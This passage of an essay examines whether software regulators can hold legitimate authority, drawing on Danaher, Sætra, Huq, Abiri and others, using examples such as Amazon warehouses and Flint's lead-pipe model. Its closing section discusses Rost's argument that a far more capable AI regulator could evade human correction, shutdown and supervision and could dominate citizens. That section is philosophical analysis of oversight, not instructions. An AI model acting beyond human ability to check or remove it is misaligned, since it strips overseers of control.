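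A legislature can also supply the missing authorisation. People already live under interest rates set by unelected central bankers, because an elected parliament gave the bankers that job and can take it away. A parliament could authorise the ideal regulator in the same way. Estlund's objection therefore rules out treating a good record as a substitute for authorisation, but it doesn't rule out machine regulators altogether.

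### Danaher's threat of algocracy

A parliament could properly authorise the software and people could still be unable to understand the decisions they live under. Danaher (2016) argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that this also damages legitimacy. He judges a procedure by both its results and how it treats people. A court judged only by its results could mistreat witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate, and if results didn't count, people would have to accept disastrous decisions as long as everyone had taken part respectfully.

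Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decision-making. In his view, a legitimate process must let people take part in it and understand it, and this reliance reduces their ability to do both. He distinguishes this concern from worries about privacy, which could arise even if everyone understood how a system worked.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. A traditional warehouse keeps books with books and furniture with furniture, so a new worker can find her way around. In some of its large warehouses, Amazon used software that put each item wherever there was space and recorded its barcode. The method wastes less and moves stock faster, and everyone can understand its purpose. But nobody can find anything without the software, so the workers follow a route it plots for them. He fears that public decision-making could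 likewise start with systems that are fairly easy to follow and come to depend on ones that people can't understand.

Whether good results are enough depends largely on how much people have to understand about the software. Danaher considers a program that selects people for tax investigations. He says that respecting people as equals means letting them examine and criticise the factors it uses, not just telling them that it picks those most likely to be evading tax, though they needn't know every technical detail. He expects this to be difficult because companies and agencies keep their methods secret, learned models are hard to interpret, and each program works on top of many others.

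Danaher doesn't want to get rid of such systems. Understaffed tax offices need help finding evasion, and he takes seriously legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. The remedies he considers include human review and, at the most extreme, merging people with machines. He doubts any one of them would be enough, although a combination might be.

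The first premise may be too strong. Few people understand how a central bank chooses an interest rate, but most don't conclude that it has no right to set one. Danaher could answer that economists outside the bank understand the process and can criticise it in public, so anyone who wants to understand it can at least find out, whereas it might be impossible for anyone to understand a learned policy.

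*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* accepts that opacity can remove legitimacy, but only because opaque government then violates rights and obligations. Suppose Lena can't appeal because nobody can tell her what she did wrong. On this view, the decision is illegitimate because she was denied an appeal. This argument might not apply to the ideal regulator, since an employee reverses its mistakes within a day. Danaher's version would still apply, because it holds that people have a claim to understand even correct decisions.

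### Reasons that people can use

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) takes up a more exact test for courts and government agencies, offered by the political theorists Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari. Officials in a democracy apply laws that elected legislators made, so their decisions are legitimate only if they serve the legislators' ends, rest on reasons that connect the case to those ends, and make those reasons accessible to the people affected.

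The theory behind this comes from the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who holds that people must be able to see that the state treats them as equals. Because people disagree about justice, make mistakes and favour their own interests, equal treatment that nobody can recognise isn't enough. This view goes further than treating reason-giving as part of accountability, because on this view a correct decision without accessible reasons is defective even if nobody complains.

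Suppose a law stops a benefit when a person's monthly income exceeds 1,000 dollars. A clerk can write, "You earned 1,150 dollars in May." That sentence connects the law to a fact about the claimant, and she can dispute it by producing her payslip. If a learned model stops the benefit because she resembles people who earned too much, the reason depends on other people's incomes, and she may be unable to dispute it because she does resemble them.

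This objection is strong against software that makes final decisions about benefits or penalties, but weaker against software that only chooses which files a clerk should open, because the clerk has to find a reason in the law before stopping anything. Choosing the files can also do harm, as people in Amsterdam and the Netherlands learned, but a short investigation needs less justification than the loss of an income.

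The argument also applies better to some laws than to others. If a legislature passed a law telling the tax office to investigate whichever returns a tested model ranks highest, the ranking would connect each investigation quite directly to the legislators' aims. Taxpayers would still need a way to see that the ranking treats them as equals. Where nobody can explain individual decisions, Abiri suggests substitutes for explanation: stable published principles about what the system will and won't do, short letters in plain language for serious decisions, and a reliable way to have them reconsidered.

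### Sætra's magical decision box

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, asks whether objections like these defeat the case for machine government. He imagines a society that finds a box of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it does much better than human experts, with no major errors found, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

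His defence has three premises. The first is that a society should judge policies by its own fundamental values, and that the first task of politics is to find out what those are. The second is that the society should then carry out the policies that serve those values best. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and carrying out the best policies in certain scientific, engineering and economic matters. He assumes the third premise for the sake of argument, and says the paper can be considered "null and void" until that premise comes true.

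He then considers five political harms that might follow even if the policies were excellent.

| Possible harm | Sætra's reply |
|---|---|
| People need political activity to live well | Most take little part now, and could debate society's values instead of technical policy |
| People won't regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it | They could choose its goals and help to design its algorithms |
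| Computers can't make moral decisions | They already affect people's wellbeing, for example in cars and bail decisions, and people can take responsibility for them |
| Nobody can follow the reasoning | People can judge the results, as politicians do with human experts |
| Nobody is accountable | The law could hold the producers responsible, or a human council could control the system |

Sætra concludes that none of these harms defeats the proposal if people keep democratic control of their society's fundamental values. They must also have backup and control systems, in case the software fails or they want to use less of it. Because companies build such software for profit, it would need strong supervision, which a magical box might not. The defence is "shallow" partly because he sets aside bias, privacy and the loss of freedom. So he supports a much more limited proposal than the word "technocracy"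 suggests.

His reply about participation is partly convincing. It is easier to argue about whether poorer sellers should come first than about a formula for commissions, so more people could join in. He cites WeBuildAI, a project in which people affected by a food donation service helped to design the algorithm that allocated its deliveries. The service became more efficient, and people thought the results were fairer. But one food charity is limited evidence for how this would work in a state, and goals can't be fully separated from means. A society might agree to reduce fraud without harming honest people too much, but the software would still have to determine how much harm to allow.

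The reply about morality misses part of the objection. Sætra argues that if computers mustn't affect people's wellbeing, then even automatic braking in cars would be ruled out. But regulation, unlike automatic braking, involves a claim that people have a duty to obey. He also claims that a decision is transparent "if nothing is hidden or secret", but this doesn't help the claimant in the last example, who could read every number in the model and still have no reason that she could dispute.

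The second premise has the gap that Estlund identified. Even if a society should carry out the best policies, it doesn't follow that whoever finds them may impose them. A parliament could consider the box's policies and adopt nearly all of them. Sætra writes that if the box were a mystical device that people hadn't made, no group would have a reason to object to its rule. But somebody would still have to enforce its decisions, and people could ask who had authorized the police to do so.

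Sætra leaves the question open. According to the University of Oslo, he argues that if people value democracy and human involvement in politics, they may need to develop new and stronger defences of them.

### A right to a human decision?

Some people think that a decision about a person's life should come from another person, however well software would do. Article 22 of the GDPR gives this idea some legal force in Europe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly held that a risk score may not determine whether an offender can safely stay in the community, so a judge has to decide.

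Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for individual and reasoned treatment, and wider social harms. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. The accuracy argument, for instance, fails wherever software is more accurate than people. He discusses only decisions that agencies make in large numbers and have enough past data to predict, such as those about welfare and bail, and leaves out many matters that go to trial.

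Huq adds that the contrast between human and machine decisions is less sharp than it looks, because people choose the data and design the model. He suggests that supporters of a right to a human decision really want human involvement at a particular time. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official looked into the result and found the mistake. Her story is a good argument for a human appeal, but it doesn't show that an official should have made the first decision.

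Even an appeal to a person has drawbacks. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* acknowledges that people can respond to new arguments in ways that a mechanical process can't, but it reports that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. This fits the evidence about judges who overrule bail recommendations.

Huq would usually give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" rather than a human one. In the usual statistical sense, a model is calibrated if about 10 percent of the people it scores at a 10 percent risk of fraud turn out to be fraudsters. Courts could check this more easily than a clerk's instincts. But if the model gives that score to 1,000 people, about 900 of them are honest, and none of them can tell from their own case whether the model is calibrated. The court's choice of fairness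 measure also matters, since calibration can conflict with equal error rates.

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) supports Huq's view that people should ask for better decisions, whether from humans or machines. Some lawyers would go further and give people a right to demand automation wherever it outperforms officials.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the premise that human decisions are so flawed that replacing them with machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. A clerk may waive a late fee for a seller whose father has just died. Engineers could write an exception for bereavement, but they couldn't list everything that might call for mercy. But a clerk may show mercy only to people she likes, and a seller she refuses will never find out that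 she waived the fee for others.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson raised an objection in 2019 that doesn't depend on results. They argued that in a democracy, the people who judge others should themselves be liable to judgment. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that a jury could one day try her, but software can't be put on trial. The argument is persuasive for punishment, because a conviction expresses a community's blame, but it gives little reason to have a person decide whether to delay Lena's payment by two days.

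Supporters of a right to a human decision also have to say what counts as one. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for software to draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would sign the draft if she agreed with it and revise it if she didn't. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The claimant would receive a ruling signed by a person who hadn't come up with the reasons in it. Five minutes might not be enough for the referee to read the transcript, so a claimant who wanted a person to consider the case might not get that.

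### Consent and the freedom to leave

The marketplace's owner may reply that none of this applies to him, because sellers agreed to his terms and can leave at any time. Consent can create authority. A chess player who enters a tournament, for example, has to accept the arbiter's rulings, and it hardly matters whether the arbiter is a program. But the owner's argument works only if the seller knows roughly what she is agreeing to, has a reasonable alternative, and can leave later without ruinous loss.

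An amateur who sells one camera a year meets all three conditions fairly easily, but Lena, who makes her living on the marketplace, may not. Suppose she earns 18,000 dollars a year there but would earn only 10,000 in her first year elsewhere, because she can't take her 900 good reviews with her. The software could cost her almost 8,000 dollars that year before she would be better off leaving. The philosopher David Hume made a similar point about governments in 1748, when he compared a poor peasant to a man carried aboard a ship asleep. The man hardly consents to the captain's rule by staying, since he would have to leap into the ocean to escape it.

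Payment networks can be harder to leave. Mastercard keeps a list of businesses whose card accounts a bank has closed for reasons such as fraud or too many disputed payments. Other banks check the list before they open an account, and an entry normally stays on it for five years. A listed shop can go to another bank, but the listing still affects its dealings there.

Obedience doesn't prove consent either. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) gives the example of Meta, which redesigned its data systems to comply with European privacy law. Meta earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and has paid heavy fines there, so its compliance shows only that disobedience was expensive. The same is true of a seller who puts up with a commission. Mei and Broyde argue that the people subject to public algorithms must authorise them through representative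 institutions, and that local bodies such as tenant councils should be able to refuse them. This would give people real power, but if every town could refuse a tax, it would soon raise very little.

Private companies have tried to earn legitimacy by copying public institutions. Meta set up an Oversight Board, which works somewhat like a court, to review its decisions about what people may post. Abiri thinks such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary but can't justify the company having so much power. He recommends placing private systems under rules that the public has helped to make. For the marketplace, this might mean a law on suspensions and an elected sellers' council. Letting Lena take her reviews to a competitor would also help, because staying would then be better evidence that she accepted the rules.

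### Acceptance and legitimacy

Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully. Social scientists can measure such beliefs. In an experiment published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people in Germany to assess European Union decision-making by elected politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. Participants considered decisions by politicians alone the most democratic. They rated joint decisions about as highly as those by politicians alone for procedure and results, but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

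A survey published by IE University in Madrid in 2021 seems to suggest the opposite. It asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some of their national legislators with an algorithm. In Europe, 51 percent were in favour, although 69 percent of people in the United Kingdom were against. The answers may partly reflect what people thought of their politicians. Both studies are several years old and asked about imaginary systems, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to a real one now.

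The Regulatory Review suggests that the public, which now prefers human decisions, may in time call for AI to make them instead. That could happen just because people get used to the software. If its right to regulate depended on their approval, it would then gain that right without anyone improving or authorising it. People may also approve because they don't know how the software treats them, or because a regulator has timed its fees to please them. Even if a majority approves, that doesn't settle what the software may do to a minority.

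Public rejection of a system doesn't prove that the system is illegitimate either. The city of Flint, Michigan, used a learning model to predict which homes had dangerous lead water pipes. Huq recounts how the city gave up this highly effective tool in 2018 under pressure from the community and went back to human decisions. Alexis Madrigal reported in The Atlantic that crews found pipes to replace at about 70 percent of the homes they dug up in 2017, but at only 15 percent in 2018. Residents had disliked seeing crews skip houses on their street. The city's elected leaders had the authority to choose the worse method, but families who waited longer for safe pipes had good reason to object to that choice.

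Still, beliefs about legitimacy have practical effects. Abiri stresses that people cooperate more readily with rules they see as rightful, and a regulator they distrust may get worse data and face more evasion. The ideal regulator could therefore produce worse results if people refused to recognise its authority.

### Regulators far more capable than people

The ideal regulator is better than a clerk at a few tasks, and people can check its record. Rost asks what would happen if software far surpassed human abilities in general. He argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled think in similar ways and at similar levels. A parliament can supervise a central bank because its members, with some help, can judge how well the bank is doing. If the bank understood parliament much better than parliament understood the bank, supervision could fail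 even if parliament kept all its legal powers.

Rost tests such an authority on six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or shut it down, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience under stress. He finds structural failures in four. Better institutions might solve two of them by limiting its scope and keeping government working under stress. He thinks the other two need new political theory: people couldn't follow the reasons for its decisions, and they would be subject to domination. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as being subject to someone's uncontrolled power to interfere, even if that person never uses it. By this definition, a kind master still dominates a slave, and a kind and brilliant machine could dominate its citizens.

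The requirements also stop working as separate safeguards if neither courts nor parliaments can understand the regulator. Today a court can catch what a parliament misses, but then both would fail for the same reason. Even Raz's theory gives little support to such a regulator, because Rost reads it as requiring that people can still assess the authority's performance for themselves.

For Rost, failing any one of the six requirements is enough to reject a proposal, though he admits that existing institutions don't meet them all perfectly. The standard is hard to meet, and the authority he describes doesn't exist. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, think that certain advanced systems already act as centres of power alongside people, states and companies, and propose checks and balances among all four. But having power doesn't give a system the right to it,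 and they don't claim that these systems are persons.

People can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have found themselves, such as a completed sudoku. The results of regulation are rarely so easy to check. If the economy grows by 2 percent under a machine's tax policy, voters can't see how much it would have grown under another one. They would need a forecast to estimate that, and the machine might be the best forecaster.

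Rost considers fiduciary theory the approach most favorable to such an authority. It treats a government as a kind of trustee. People needn't choose a trustee or follow all his reasoning, but he must act in their interests, and somebody must be able to remove him. A court can remove a child's guardian because the judge understands the job as well as the guardian does. A human judge couldn't assess a regulator in the same way if it were far more capable than any person. Another program might be able to, but people would then have to decide which of the two to believe.
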